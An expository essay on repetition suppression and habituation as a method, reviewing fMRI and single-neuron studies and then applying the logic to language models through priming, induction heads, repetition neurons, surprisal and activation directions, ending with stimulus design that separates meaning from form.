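A single image can't distinguish the voxels, because each voxel's response is an average over its neurons. Showing the large image after the earlier images does distinguish them, because in the first voxel it activates neurons that have not yet responded to anything. Grill-Spector and Malach therefore took suppression that continues after a change of form as a sign that the same neurons respond to both forms. They found that the lateral occipital complex, an object-recognition region, was less sensitive to an object's size and position than to its lighting and the angle of view.

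Malach also describes an experiment with morphed faces that resembles the one on "ba" and "pa". Sharon Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues repeated a face and then altered it by fixed steps. Even the smallest step brought the response back when the faces were upright, but the same changes brought it back more gradually when the faces were upside down. Recovery correlated with how well people could see the difference, so the response followed what they perceived more closely than the size of the physical change.

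A researcher studying a language model does not have to average in this way. But the same problem arises if they reduce a layer to a single number or use surprisal, which depends on the whole model.

### The same quantity as dots and as digits

Showing the same object at two sizes reveals little about meaning. Numbers are a better test, because a cloud of twenty dots and the numeral 20 look nothing alike but stand for the same quantity.

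Piazza and colleagues (2007), in *A magnitude code common to numerosities and number symbols in human intraparietal cortex*, repeatedly showed people a quantity as either dots or digits, then presented a new number, sometimes in the other notation. They focused on part of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe that becomes active in many number tasks. According to Medical Xpress (2007), some new numbers were close to the repeated one and others were far from it. The region's response recovered more for the distant numbers, whether or not the notation had changed. They found the same result when they located the region with a separate scan of people doing mental arithmetic.

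The comparison between near and far numbers is the best part of the design. Switching from dots to digits changes the whole display, which might by itself bring back some of the response. But the display changes just as much for near numbers as for far ones, so the switch can't easily explain why far numbers bring back more. The conclusion also doesn't depend on finding no recovery, which would prove little in a noisy experiment.

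Other evidence suggests that the brain treats the notations differently. Roi Cohen Kadosh and colleagues reported in 2007 that the right parietal lobe responds more to digits than to number words. In the same year, Ilka Diester and Andreas Nieder found that most of the neurons they recorded in the monkey intraparietal sulcus were selective for either dots or digits. In *Symbols Are Special*, Sokolowski, Hawes and colleagues used fMRI adaptation in 45 adults to map responses to number symbols, quantities and physical sizes. They found responses to symbols in the left inferior parietal lobule and responses to quantities and sizes in the right intraparietal sulcus. They concluded that the brain processes symbolic and nonsymbolic numbers in entirely distinct areas.

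A stronger response to digits than to words doesn't rule out a shared code, since a region can register both the quantity and the notation. The single-neuron recordings are more awkward for Piazza and colleagues. If most neurons respond to only one notation, suppression could cross from dots to digits through a minority that respond to both, or through connections between the two groups. In either case the brain would be linking the notations by quantity, but most of the neurons involved would not be the notation-blind kind in the second column of the table. (The monkeys may also be a poor guide here, as people use digits all their lives.)

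### The same word in two languages

Translation changes the form of a word more thoroughly than most paraphrases do. Klein, Zatorre and colleagues (2006), in *Bilingual brain organization*, played words through earphones to 16 native English speakers who had learned French as a second language. Each trial consisted of five repetitions of one word and then a sixth word:

| First five words | Sixth word | What changes |
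|---|---|---|
| bed | bed | Nothing |
| bed | pig | Sound and meaning |
| bed | lit (French for "bed") | Sound and language |
| bed | pomme (French for "apple") | Sound, language and meaning |

Four more conditions began with a French word. Participants heard each condition 28 times, with new words in every trial, and only had to listen.

If the neurons responded to meaning alone, "lit" should have left the response as low as a sixth "bed" did. Instead, the response recovered in much the same places as it did after "pig". Recovery in one of these, the superior temporal gyrus, is unsurprising because this region processes speech sounds and "lit" sounds nothing like "bed". But the response also recovered in the left inferior frontal cortex.

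The opposite direction gave a different result. When five repetitions of a French word came before its English translation, the temporal regions recovered but the left inferior frontal region showed no detectable recovery. This looks like transfer of meaning, but Klein and colleagues cite a theory that people translate into their native language through direct links between words, without going through the meaning. A listener who hears "lampe" five times may silently supply the English word, which would make the English probe partly a repetition. With 16 participants, the lack of a detectable recovery is also weak evidence.

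Evidence for transfer is clearer in Chee and colleagues (2003), *Common and segregated neuronal networks for different languages revealed using functional magnetic resonance adaptation*. English-Chinese bilinguals read pairs of words in quick succession. In left prefrontal and temporal regions, the signal rose less when the second word had the same meaning as the first, both in English-only pairs and in mixed-language pairs. English and Chinese use unrelated scripts, so shared letters can't explain the reduction in the mixed-language pairs. Klein and colleagues report that the mixed-language pairs also produced a larger response than the English-only pairs in several left-hemisphere regions. Chee and colleagues attributed this to the extra attention that reading two scripts requires.

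The experiments differ in too many ways to say why one found more transfer. Chee's participants were proficient early bilinguals who read pairs of words, while Klein's varied widely in proficiency and listened to runs of six words. Even within Klein's experiment, transfer depended on the brain region and the direction of translation.

A paraphrased sentence often keeps some of the original words, so a weak response to it may be due to the repeated words rather than the repeated meaning. *The neuronal infrastructure of speaking* (2012) had people describe pictures while separately varying whether the meaning, words and syntax of the sentences repeated, then looked for brain areas that adapted to each kind of repetition. A test that varies only the whole sentence cannot show which of the three an area responds to.

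### Neurons that group calls by what they signal

*The Neurophysiology of Functionally Meaningful Categories* (Gifford, MacLean and colleagues, 2005) came closest to repeating the vervet experiment with recordings from neurons. Rhesus macaques give two different-sounding calls, the "harmonic arch" and the "warble", when they find rare, high-quality food, and a third, the "grunt", for common, low-quality food. The researchers recorded from 97 neurons in two macaques' ventral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that receives input from auditory areas. They tested 53 of these neurons with food calls, 32 of them in every condition.

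The monkeys heard one call several times and then a test call. Gifford and colleagues compared the neurons' firing in the 300 milliseconds after the test call began with their firing when the same recording came up in a random sequence. Firing did not reliably differ when a warble followed harmonic arches, or the reverse. The neurons fired more than in the random sequence when a grunt followed either of the high-quality calls, or when a high-quality call followed grunts. To check whether any large change in sound would have this effect, the experimenters tested another 18 neurons by switching between two kinds of filtered noise that mean nothing to a macaque, and found no reliable change in firing.

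This is good evidence that the neurons registered a difference between the two classes of call, but it is not evidence of habituation, because firing did not reliably decline as a call repeated. There was therefore no suppression that could transfer from arches to warbles. The claim that the neurons treated arches and warbles as equivalent also rests on a failure to find a difference, and the published tests compare each kind of change with the random sequence, not with the other kinds of change.

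The neurons' responses also differed from the monkeys' behaviour. In earlier playback experiments, macaques that had habituated to harmonic arches stayed habituated when they heard a grunt, but this kind of change made the neurons fire more. Gifford and colleagues used the mismatch to argue that the neurons were not simply tracking the caller's emotional state, although they accept that emotion may play a part, since callers are more excited about rare food. In a test on a network, activations and outputs from the same system can likewise give different results.

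The answer also depends on where the electrode is. According to Tsunada and Cohen's (2014) review, *Neural mechanisms of auditory categorization*, the early stages of the auditory pathway mostly encode the acoustic features of complex sounds. Neurons at the next stage can respond to categories of speech sound, and their responses switch abruptly partway along a series of sounds from "bad" to "dad". Categories based on what a call signals appear later still, in the prefrontal cortex.

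### Why the inference can fail

The table of imaginary voxels assumes that a neuron responding equally to two images also adapts equally to them. Sawamura, Orban and Vogels (2006), in *Selectivity of Neuronal Adaptation Does Not Match Response Selectivity*, tested this on single neurons in the macaque inferotemporal cortex. They chose pairs of images to which a neuron responded similarly and showed one after the other. The response to the second image was reduced, but by less than when the same image appeared twice.

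Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second to a cup and 20 times to a shoe. After a cup, it might fire 12 times a second to another cup but 16 to a shoe. An fMRI experimenter would see the signal partly recover and might conclude that some neurons distinguish cups from shoes, even though this neuron normally responds equally to both. One possible reason is that repetition weakens the connections into the neuron rather than the neuron's own ability to fire. Signals from the cup and the shoe arrive through partly different connections, so seeing a cup weakens only some of the connections the shoe uses. Partial recovery can therefore occur even when a neuron responds equally to both objects, and experimenters who take it as proof of separate coding will underestimate how much a system generalises.

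A second problem is that adaptation in one brain area changes the responses of the areas it feeds into. Larsson, Solomon and Kohn, in *fMRI adaptation revisited*, review evidence that much of the adaptation to simple visual features in later areas begins in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Later areas can even seem to gain a sensitivity they normally lack. Area V4, for instance, doesn't usually respond selectively to the direction of motion, but it does after the viewer has adapted to motion, because its inputs have changed. An experimenter who scanned only V4 would wrongly conclude that V4 itself makes distinctions that are actually made in other areas.

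Malach replies that most of a cortical neuron's connections are with near neighbours, so even if adaptation happens at the inputs, those inputs mostly come from the same voxel. Barron and colleagues agree that this reduces the problem, and add that some regions seem to inherit little adaptation. But this defence doesn't apply to a standard transformer, where each layer takes its input from earlier layers, so a layer's response to a paraphrase could weaken merely because an earlier layer's did.

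Repetition can also strengthen a response. A V1 neuron responds to one spot in the visual field, and stimuli around that spot inhibit it. Adaptation to a stimulus in the surrounding area weakens this inhibition, so the neuron responds more. In a 2015 fMRI study, Larsson and a colleague found that V1 responded less to a small striped patch if an earlier patch had appeared in the same place, and more if the earlier patch had been slightly to one side. When a response returns, it may therefore reflect both less suppression and some enhancement.

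The original logic still has some support. Alink, Abdulrahman and Henson (2018), in *Forward models demonstrate that repetition suppression is best modelled by local neural scaling*, simulated four ways repetition might change neurons, each acting across three ranges of neurons, and compared the simulations with six features of the data from two fMRI experiments. Only one model fitted all six, and in it repetition reduces each neuron's response by an amount that depends on how far the repeated stimulus is from the one the neuron prefers. This is roughly what a test of similarity needs, although the model that best fits fMRI data among those compared may not describe how neurons work.

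### Expectation

People often expect a repeated stimulus. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues showed people repeated faces in 2008 and found, according to Larsson and colleagues, that the brain's fusiform face area responded more when a stimulus was infrequent and therefore unexpected. Summerfield and colleagues concluded that the weaker response to repeated faces was more likely caused by fulfilled expectations than by adaptation. However, their participants had to attend to the faces. When Larsson and another colleague repeated the experiment in 2012 with a demanding task that drew attention away from the faces, the effect of expectation disappeared but repetition suppression remained.

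That doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier experiment by Justin Gardner and colleagues, V4 responded to novelty even while people were doing another task. But recordings from single neurons in monkeys have found no effect of expectation. *Adaptation of the inferior temporal neurons and efficient visual processing*, a 2024 review, still lists the link with prediction and the difficulty of locating adaptation among the open issues for fMRI.

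The effects of expectation are harder to remove in a language model than in a brain, because the model is trained to predict the next token and a distracting task won't stop it from predicting. If every text in an experiment repeats the same sentence five times, a low response to the fifth copy may reflect the pattern of repetition as much as the sentence. The experimenter can still vary how predictable a repetition is and check whether the response changes.

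### Short and long primes

Even the direction of the effect can depend on how long the first stimulus lasts. David Huber and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 2003 that neural habituation helps the brain keep successive objects apart, by quieting the response to an object it has just identified. Jacob and Huber (2019), in *Neural Habituation Enhances Novelty Detection*, give the central equation of their model:

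output = (*v* − *Θ*) × *a*

Here *v* is how strongly a group of neurons is active, *Θ* is the threshold for firing, and *a* is the share of neurotransmitter still available to pass the signal on. After a brief prime, *v* is still high and *a* has hardly fallen, so leftover activity adds to the response to the next stimulus. A longer prime uses up neurotransmitter. If only a third is left, equally active neurons pass on a third as much signal.

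Jacob and Huber showed 20 people a prime word for either 50 or 400 milliseconds, then a target word for about 75 milliseconds, then a patterned mask and a third word. Participants judged whether the third word matched the target. The hard trials were those in which it matched the prime instead. On these trials, people did little better than chance after a 50-millisecond prime, because they confused the prime with the target. They were much more accurate after a 400-millisecond prime. In an earlier experiment, Huber had used primes lasting from 17 milliseconds to 2 seconds. Primes of 50 and 150 milliseconds helped people identify the same word again, while primes of 400 milliseconds and 2 seconds made it harder.

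At some duration in between, the two effects should cancel out. An experimenter who tested only that duration would find no effect of the prime and might conclude that the system hadn't connected the prime with the probe.

A similar effect, which psychologists call semantic satiation, occurs when people repeat a word until it seems to lose its meaning. In a 2010 study by Xing Tian and Huber, participants judged whether a word belonged to a category. They became slower when the same category label was repeated, but not when different members of the category replaced it. Tian and Huber concluded that repetition weakens the link from a word to its meaning but leaves the meaning itself intact. If so, exact repetition is a poor way to habituate a representation of meaning. A paraphrase would reach the same meaning through a link that repetition hadn't weakened and bring the response back, so the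 experimenter would wrongly conclude that the system follows surface form.

### Rules for measuring inside a system

A language model has no neurotransmitter to run out of and no blood flow to blur the signal, but most of these mistakes are still possible. They suggest some rules:

- Check that exact repetition weakens the response at the place you are measuring. If it doesn't, as in the macaque neurons, a weak response to a paraphrase is not transfer of habituation.
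- Treat transfer as a matter of degree. A paraphrase that receives half the suppression of an exact repeat may still share a representation with the original.
- Record the response to each stimulus alone as well. Sawamura and colleagues could detect the mismatch between adaptation and response only because they had measured both.
- Measure the earlier stages too, and do not credit a layer with a distinction that an earlier layer has already made.
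- Vary the amount of repetition. One setting may fall where help and hindrance cancel out.
- Vary how predictable the repetition is, separately from whether it occurs.
- Compare changes of form with changes of meaning directly, preferably at several distances, as Piazza and colleagues did with near and far numbers. One response that fails to return is much weaker evidence.

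## Choosing how to repeat and what to measure

A transformer whose weights stay fixed does not fatigue with repeated use, so an experimenter has to choose a stand-in for habituation. The experimenter can put the prime in the same text as the probe and rely on attention to carry its effect forward, or train the model briefly on the prime, which changes the weights, and then present the probe in a new text. Either procedure usually makes the repeated material easier to predict, but the two can give different results for how far the effect spreads to a paraphrase, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

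The experimenter also has to choose which response to measure. Repetition lowers some quantities inside a model and raises others, so saying that "the response" weakened means little without naming the quantity.

### Training the network on the prime

The first method used, which came from research on reading, changes the network's weights. People seem to read a rare construction faster after meeting it several times. In *A Neural Model of Adaptation in Reading*, van Schijndel and Linzen (2018) built a similar adjustment into an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word and keeps a running memory. After each sentence, they measured the network's prediction error, adjusted the weights one step to reduce it, and used the new weights for the next sentence.

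On ten stories, this cut the network's perplexity from 141.49 to 86.99, which means surprisal fell by about 0.7 bits per word. Perplexity expresses surprisal as roughly the number of equally likely words over which a prediction is spread.

A further experiment measured adaptation to words and to syntax separately. English has two constructions for giving and throwing: "The boy threw the dog the ball" (double object) and "The boy threw the ball to the dog" (prepositional). Van Schijndel and Linzen mixed 100 double-object sentences with 1,000 unrelated ones, updated the network on all of them and then froze the weights. One test set contained the prepositional versions of the same 100 sentences, which kept the old words but changed the construction. The other contained 100 new double-object sentences that shared no content words with the old ones. At the best setting, perplexity fell by 94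 percent on the set with the old words and by 84 percent on the set with the old construction.

Part of both drops may have come from the network adapting to short, simple sentences in general, since it had learned from Wikipedia. Testing it on short sentences with neither the old words nor the old construction would have measured that part. The prepositional versions mean the same as the originals, so the 94 percent mixes the effect of repeated words with any effect of repeated meaning.

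The result also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The best rate was around 2. At 20, transfer to the old construction declined more than transfer to the old words, and at 200 the network's perplexity was in the billions. Changing the learning rate can therefore shift the balance between the two kinds of transfer, even with the same stimuli and network.

Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, turned the procedure into a measure of similarity. They took 75 LSTMs, trained each one further on 20 sentences with structure X, and measured how far surprisal fell on 50 sentences with structure Y:

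A(*Y* | *X*) = surprisal of *Y* before training on *X* − surprisal of *Y* after training on *X*

If X and Y are unrelated in the network, A should be about zero. However, structures that were more surprising to begin with had further to fall. Prasad and colleagues fitted a straight line to this relationship and subtracted it:

AE(*Y* | *X*) = A(*Y* | *X*) − *β*₁ × Surp(*Y*)

Here Surp(*Y*) is the surprisal of *Y* before training minus the average over all sentences, and *β*₁ is the slope of the line. With a slope of 0.1, for example, a structure that started 2 bits above average would lose 0.2 bits from its score.

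They compared five kinds of relative clause, such as "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed", and two kinds of sentence joined by "and". The training and test sentences shared only function words and some modifiers. For all seven structures, surprisal fell more on new sentences with the same structure than on sentences that used the same content words in a different structure. Training on one kind of relative clause also lowered surprisal more on the other kinds than on the sentences with "and". This is the same thing as transfer of habituation, and it yields the sort of similarity map that primatologists had hoped to draw for animal calls.

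Prasad and colleagues then repeated the procedure on networks with no previous training. These networks had processed only the 20 sentences, so any transfer had to come from function words such as "that" and "by". The trained networks separated the classes better than the untrained ones when the members of a class shared function words, but not for the broad class of all relative clauses, whose members have no function word in common. This weakens the evidence for an abstract category, because the broad class was the best test of one.

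In *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, Kodner and Gupta (2020) ran the test on a model that only counts runs of up to four words and so cannot represent the structure of a sentence. For six of the seven structures, it still showed more transfer within the structure than between structures. LSTMs trained on sentences with their words in random order also passed for six of the seven. Both effects were smaller than the original ones, but Prasad and colleagues had set no minimum size for a positive result. A drop in surprisal that transfers to new sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model represents abstract structure, and for the same reason it would be weak evidence that the model represents meaning.

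### How far a weight change spreads

Later work on large language models suggests that weight changes can produce too much transfer. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 odd texts, one at a time. One of them says that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards a model also offered vermilion as the colour of sand and of polluted water. The score for this spread is the average, over many prompts on the same theme, of

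*P*(keyword | prompt) after training ÷ *P*(keyword | prompt) before training

A score of 1 means no change. The spread was strong when the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand in its original text, and slight when the probability was higher. Presenting a text three times was enough to produce the pattern.

Suppose an experimenter trained a model on the sentence about joy and then measured surprisal on a paraphrase. The word "vermilion" would be less surprising in the paraphrase, but also in a sentence about sand. Only a comparison with unrelated sentences on the same theme would reveal this.

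Sun and colleagues also found that discarding the largest 8 percent of the weight changes during training reduced the spread in Google's PaLM 2 model by a median of 96 percent. The model's memory of the trained text stayed largely intact. The amount of transfer therefore depends heavily on the update rule as well as on how the network represented the sentences before training.

Weight changes can also produce too little transfer. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either through training or in the prompt. In one dataset, the training sentences named a fictional celebrity and then described the person, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right when the facts were in the prompt but almost always wrong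 after training on them, because it preferred names that had appeared as completions during training.

A reversal of this kind keeps the meaning and changes the form. So does rewording "femp are more dangerous than glon" as "glon are less dangerous than femp", where Lampinen and colleagues found a smaller advantage for the prompt over training. In a richer set of invented facts, the prompt also gave somewhat better results on simple rephrasings. Training did produce some correct reversals there, perhaps because other facts in the set pointed to the same answers. These experiments tested whether the model could pick the right answer, not whether it habituated, but they suggest that a negative result after a weight change is weak evidence about whether the original network treats two sentences as equivalent.

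Changing the weights has the advantage that the prime is no longer in the text when the model processes the probe, so attention cannot copy from it. The effect also lasts, as habituation often does in animals. After Van Schijndel and Linzen trained their network on 1,000 sentences of one genre and then on 1,000 of another, it still predicted the first genre much better than it had at the start. The procedure suits questions about what a network learns to treat alike, but it is a poor way to test what the network already treats alike because it alters the network.

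### Repeating within one text

Putting the prime in the text leaves the network unchanged. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes an early version of this method, in which researchers placed a single prime word before a sentence and checked how BERT, a model that fills in missing words, completed it.

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, extended this to whole sentences and introduced a cleaner measure. Take the probe "The guest threw the pot to the lady". One prime has the same construction ("A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker") and the other has the same content in a different construction ("A teacher cooked a worker a chicken"). The priming effect is

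log *P*(probe | matching prime) − log *P*(probe | mismatching prime)

The probe is the same sentence in both terms, so its length and the rarity of its words affect both equally. Prasad and colleagues compared different probes after the same prime, so they needed a correction. Sinclair and colleagues checked the assumptions behind that correction, a straight-line relationship with even scatter around it, and found that neither held in their data. Holding the probe fixed and varying the prime avoids the problem. The Diana monkey trials used the same design, with the same eagle shrieks following different alarms.

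In GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the matching prime made the probe more probable in 60.5 percent of cases for active sentences, 81.0 percent for passives, 65.4 percent for prepositional sentences and 72.1 percent for double-object ones. The effect grew steadily from one to five matching primes and shrank when unrelated sentences separated the prime from the probe. These results resemble two of the classic criteria for habituation, stronger effects with more repetition and recovery after a break. But the growth is harder to interpret, because Sinclair and colleagues compared several matching primes with a single mismatching one, so the amount of text also differed.

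Some models showed priming in only one direction. In a small version of DialoGPT, a dialogue model, a passive prime raised the probability of active sentences more than an active prime did. Testing only passive probes would have shown strong priming and missed that passive primes raised the probability of both kinds of sentence. Pairing every prime with every probe, as in the Campbell's monkey experiment, avoids this problem.

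In *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) used both procedures on the same sentences, either updating the weights on a single prime or putting that prime before the probe in the prompt. They tested for the inverse frequency effect, in which an unexpected prime has more influence than an expected one. "Give" usually takes the double-object construction, so a prepositional sentence with "give" should prime more strongly. The effect appeared under both procedures, and when the prime was in the prompt, it was stronger in larger models.

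Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model computes something like an error signal while it processes the prompt. They reach this conclusion by assuming, based on an argument from psychology, that only learning from errors produces the effect. Sun and colleagues found that the link between surprise and spread was much weaker when they put their odd texts in the prompt, so the two procedures differ in some respects.

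A test of meaning can compare the effect of two primes, a paraphrase of the target sentence and a surface lure, which resembles the target in form but differs in meaning. If the paraphrase is more surprising than the lure, it may have more influence for that reason alone. The experimenter should therefore match the primes for surprisal, or at least record it.

### How repetition acts inside a transformer

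A prime in the text can affect the probe only through attention, which each layer splits among several heads that work independently. Some of these, called induction heads, copy whatever followed a token the last time it appeared.

Suppose a model has processed "The lawyer sued the doctor" and has now reached "lawyer" again. Copying takes three steps:

1. During the earlier sentence, a head in an early layer adds information about the preceding token to each token's numbers. The numbers for "sued" now include a trace of "lawyer".
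2. At the second "lawyer", an induction head in a later layer compares the current token with those traces. The best match is at "sued", so the head gives it most of the weight.
3. The head copies information about "sued" to the current position, which raises the probability that "sued" comes next.

These steps don't depend on what the words mean, and they also work on a string of random tokens. Induction heads of this kind can therefore produce a large drop in surprisal for exact repetition. They would also lower surprisal on parts of "The doctor sued the lawyer", where "sued the" recurs, but would have almost no effect on "The attorney took the physician to court". If they were the only cause of transfer, a model would look as if it followed surface form.

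They are not the only cause. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate heads, which they call concept induction heads, that copy whole words and names. To find them, they used words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing). The model received a random string followed by the word, then the same string followed by the word's first token. In a corrupted version, they replaced the first half, so the word no longer appeared earlier in the text. They then took one head's output from the intact text, at the position just before the second "w", and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted text. If this raised the probability of "ax", the head's output must have carried information about more than the next token, "w".

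The heads that scored high on this measure were mostly different from the ones that scored high on copying random tokens. The two groups also attended to different places. A token head about to copy "windowpane" attends to the token "window", while a concept head attends to the end of the word, "ane", where earlier work found that information about the whole word tends to collect.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled each kind of head by replacing its outputs with an average:

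| Heads disabled | Copying random tokens | Copying English words | Translation, synonyms and antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads | Fails | Unaffected | Largely unaffected |
| Concept heads | Unaffected | Unaffected | Much worse |

These results are for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Two other models behaved similarly, but disabling the token heads in a fourth, Pythia, gave less clear results. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence instead of copying it exactly. In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translated a word from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then often translated the Spanish word into Chinese, so the concept heads seem to carry a word's meaning without its language.

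This is a plausible mechanism for transfer to a paraphrase, because a concept head could carry "lawyer" forward and make "attorney" more likely. But the head would do the same for "The physician took the attorney to court", which reverses who sued whom. The experiments involved words and short names, not the meanings of sentences. The heads also mattered for antonyms, so their output helps a model find several kinds of related words.

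The model could still copy English words after losing either kind of head because the other kind could do it. Exact repetition therefore cannot show which route a model used, and the experimenter needs changed stimuli even to learn how the baseline works.

### Activity that rises with repetition

Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which processes each token's numbers separately. Its units are called neurons, though each is just one number that the network computes. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that respond to repetition itself. For each of four models, they collected 1,000 texts in which the model had started to repeat itself, and compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before and after the repetition began:

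*Δ* = average activity after onset − average activity before onset

For a small number of neurons the difference was very large, and the activity of the top ones kept climbing as the repetition went on. They were most common in the last layer, with a smaller peak in the middle of the network. Setting these neurons to zero cut the number of repetitive texts by up to 25 percent, and adding to their activity made repetition more common. (Adding to randomly chosen neurons had some of this effect too, but less.)

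A repeated sentence can thus become less surprising while some of the neurons that process it become more active, because those neurons help to produce the repeated words. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that habituation will appear as a decrease everywhere in the network. If a neuron's activity rises with exact repetition, transfer means that it also rises after a paraphrase. Hiraoka and Inui chose the neurons whose activity increased most, so their results don't show how common increases are compared with decreases.

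Very long runs of repetition cause different problems. Attention averages over earlier tokens, and adding one more copy to an average over many identical items hardly changes it. Suppose a head gives equal weight to one unrelated token and to every copy of a repeated word. One copy then makes up half of the average and two make up two-thirds, but 30 copies make up 96.8 percent and 31 make up 96.9 percent. Barbero and colleagues proved in 2024 that repeated input can make representations collapse in this way in decoder-only models, which predict each token from those before it.

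Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, cites this proof and work by Yona and colleagues (2025) on why models break down on long runs of a single token. Yona and colleagues link the failure to attention sinks, which are positions, often at the start of a text, that receive a disproportionate share of attention. Wang found that the more times a word was repeated, the less attention each copy received, although in the next-word models the copies together received more. Whether the word became more or less probable depended partly on where in the text Wang measured the prediction.

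These findings mostly concern single words repeated many times, and repeating a sentence a few times is less extreme. Still, a test with dozens of repetitions is likely to measure how a model handles degenerate text. It is safer to start with one to five copies, the range Sinclair and colleagues used.

### Surprisal

Surprisal is the easiest response to measure because it needs only the model's output. But it does not reflect differences inside the network that leave the next-token prediction unchanged, so if habituation fails to transfer to a paraphrase, that may only mean that the shared meaning did not help the model predict the exact words. There are many ways to say that a lawyer sued a doctor, and a model that represented the event perfectly would still be unsure which wording would come next.

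A drop can also have causes unrelated to meaning. Sinclair and colleagues found that repeating only function words such as "the" and "by" strengthened priming, and for active and double-object sentences it had a larger effect than repeating the verb or all the nouns. Adding up surprisal over the whole probe hides where the drop occurred. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) therefore measures priming token by token, and finds that where priming occurs in the sentence helps explain how overlapping words affect it. In the lawsuit example, a drop at "physician" would be more interesting than one at "the".

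The raw size of a drop is hard to compare between sentences. When Sinclair and colleagues used the same sentence as prime and probe, the priming effect was 2.5 for active sentences and 10.1 for double-object ones. A drop of 2 would be most of the possible effect for an active sentence but about a fifth of it for a double-object one.

### Size, direction and distance

Measures taken from activations come closer to the question about representations, but each discards something. The size of a layer's output for a token, *h* = (*h*₁, *h*₂, …), is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Like an fMRI signal, it reduces a whole population to one number. Suppose, for illustration, that a layer's output has only two numbers, and that the same probe follows different primes:

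| Prime | Output for the probe | Size | Second number | Distance from output with no prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Same sentence | (4, 3) | 5.0 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Unrelated sentence | (2, 5) | 5.4 | 5 | 1.4 |

Measured by size, exact repetition had no effect, because a fall in the second number cancelled a rise in the first. The distance shows a change, but it is the same for the repeated sentence and the unrelated one. Only the second number shows suppression after the repeated sentence but not after the unrelated one.

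Size has a further weakness in most transformers. The layers add their outputs to a running total, and each layer rescales that total to a standard size before using it. If the whole total grows or shrinks, the next layer therefore receives much the same input. Measuring the size of what a single layer adds makes more sense, but a smaller output still shows only that the layer did less, not which content the reduction relates to. Size is therefore useful for finding where repetition has an effect, but it is weak evidence for any claim about content.

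"Distance" can refer to two comparisons. One is between the prime's activations and the probe's. It measures how similarly the network represents the two sentences, but it is not a habituation test because it doesn't measure whether a response has weakened. The other is between the probe's activations with and without the prime, as in the table. This does measure an effect of the prime, but attention also carries information about the prime into the probe's activations. A large distance may therefore mean only that the model still has access to the earlier sentence, which it would need to answer questions about it.

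Activity along a direction is more specific. A direction is a recipe for weighting the numbers in an output, *u* = (*u*₁, *u*₂, …), and the response is the weighted sum:

response = *u*₁*h*₁ + *u*₂*h*₂ + …

The second number in the table is the simplest case, with weights (0, 1). A useful direction might give high values for sentences in which a lawyer sues someone and low values for other sentences. Researchers can find candidate directions by fitting a line to labelled examples or by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features. The measure misses everything outside the chosen direction, and a direction fitted to badly chosen examples may follow a word or topic instead of the meaning.

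A direction can also hold information that the model doesn't use. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) returned to the two constructions for giving and throwing, but looked inside the network. They recorded activations at the verb after several primes with the same construction and averaged them. Adding this average to a new sentence without a prime pushed Llama 2 13B towards the primed construction. This worked reliably with averages from layer 15 of 40 onwards, but not with those from layer 10.

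They then fitted a direction for verb bias, which is how strongly a verb is associated with one construction over the other. When they edited the averages along this direction to change a verb's bias from *b* to 1 − *b*, the relation between bias and priming reversed, so the model's output depended on that direction. The averages also contained a measure of how unexpected the prime was, the error signal that the 2024 experiments had suggested. But when the averages replaced the primes, the model's later predictions did not depend on this signal.

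An experimenter who recorded only activity along the error direction could have seen a clear effect of the prime and wrongly assumed that it affected the model's behavior. Suppression along a direction supports the claim that the network represents something at that layer, but showing that the network uses it also requires editing the activations.

Surprisal is enough if the claim is only that a model predicts paraphrases more easily after the original. If the claim is about representations, the experimenter should measure activity along a direction and use surprisal to check the output. The experimenter should choose the direction and layer with one set of sentences and test transfer on another. Otherwise the selection itself can produce the effect, because among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will appear to respond to any given paraphrase by chance.

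## Building stimuli that separate meaning from form

Whatever response an experimenter measures, the result is only as informative as the sentences. To find out whether a response follows form or meaning, the experimenter varies the two independently, which gives four kinds of probe. With "The lawyer sued the doctor" as the prime, they might be:

| | Same meaning | New meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same form** | The lawyer sued the doctor | The doctor sued the lawyer |
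| **New form** | The attorney took the physician to court | The gardener watered the roses |

The design crosses meaning with form, so a probe can share both with the prime, only one, or neither. A response that follows meaning should be weak when the probe shares the prime's meaning and strong when it doesn't, regardless of form. A response that follows form should be weak when the probe shares the prime's form and strong when it doesn't, regardless of meaning. A probe that looks or sounds like the prime but means something else is called a surface lure. Its form matches the prime's only approximately, because changing the meaning nearly always requires some change to the text.

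### The cell missing from the monkey experiments

The three conditions of the main Diana monkey experiment, by Zuberbühler and colleagues, did not include a surface lure.

The females stayed quiet when eagle shrieks followed an eagle alarm, so habituation can transfer between sounds that are not alike. The experiment doesn't show that the two sounds must mean the same thing, because a monkey that kept quiet whenever they were similar in either form or meaning would have produced the same results in all three conditions. The results therefore support the claim that Diana monkeys respond to meaning, but not the stronger claim that they disregard sound.

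With a language model, the lure also helps distinguish meaning from topic, because a layer that represents only that a sentence is about a lawsuit would respond weakly to "The doctor sued the lawyer" too.

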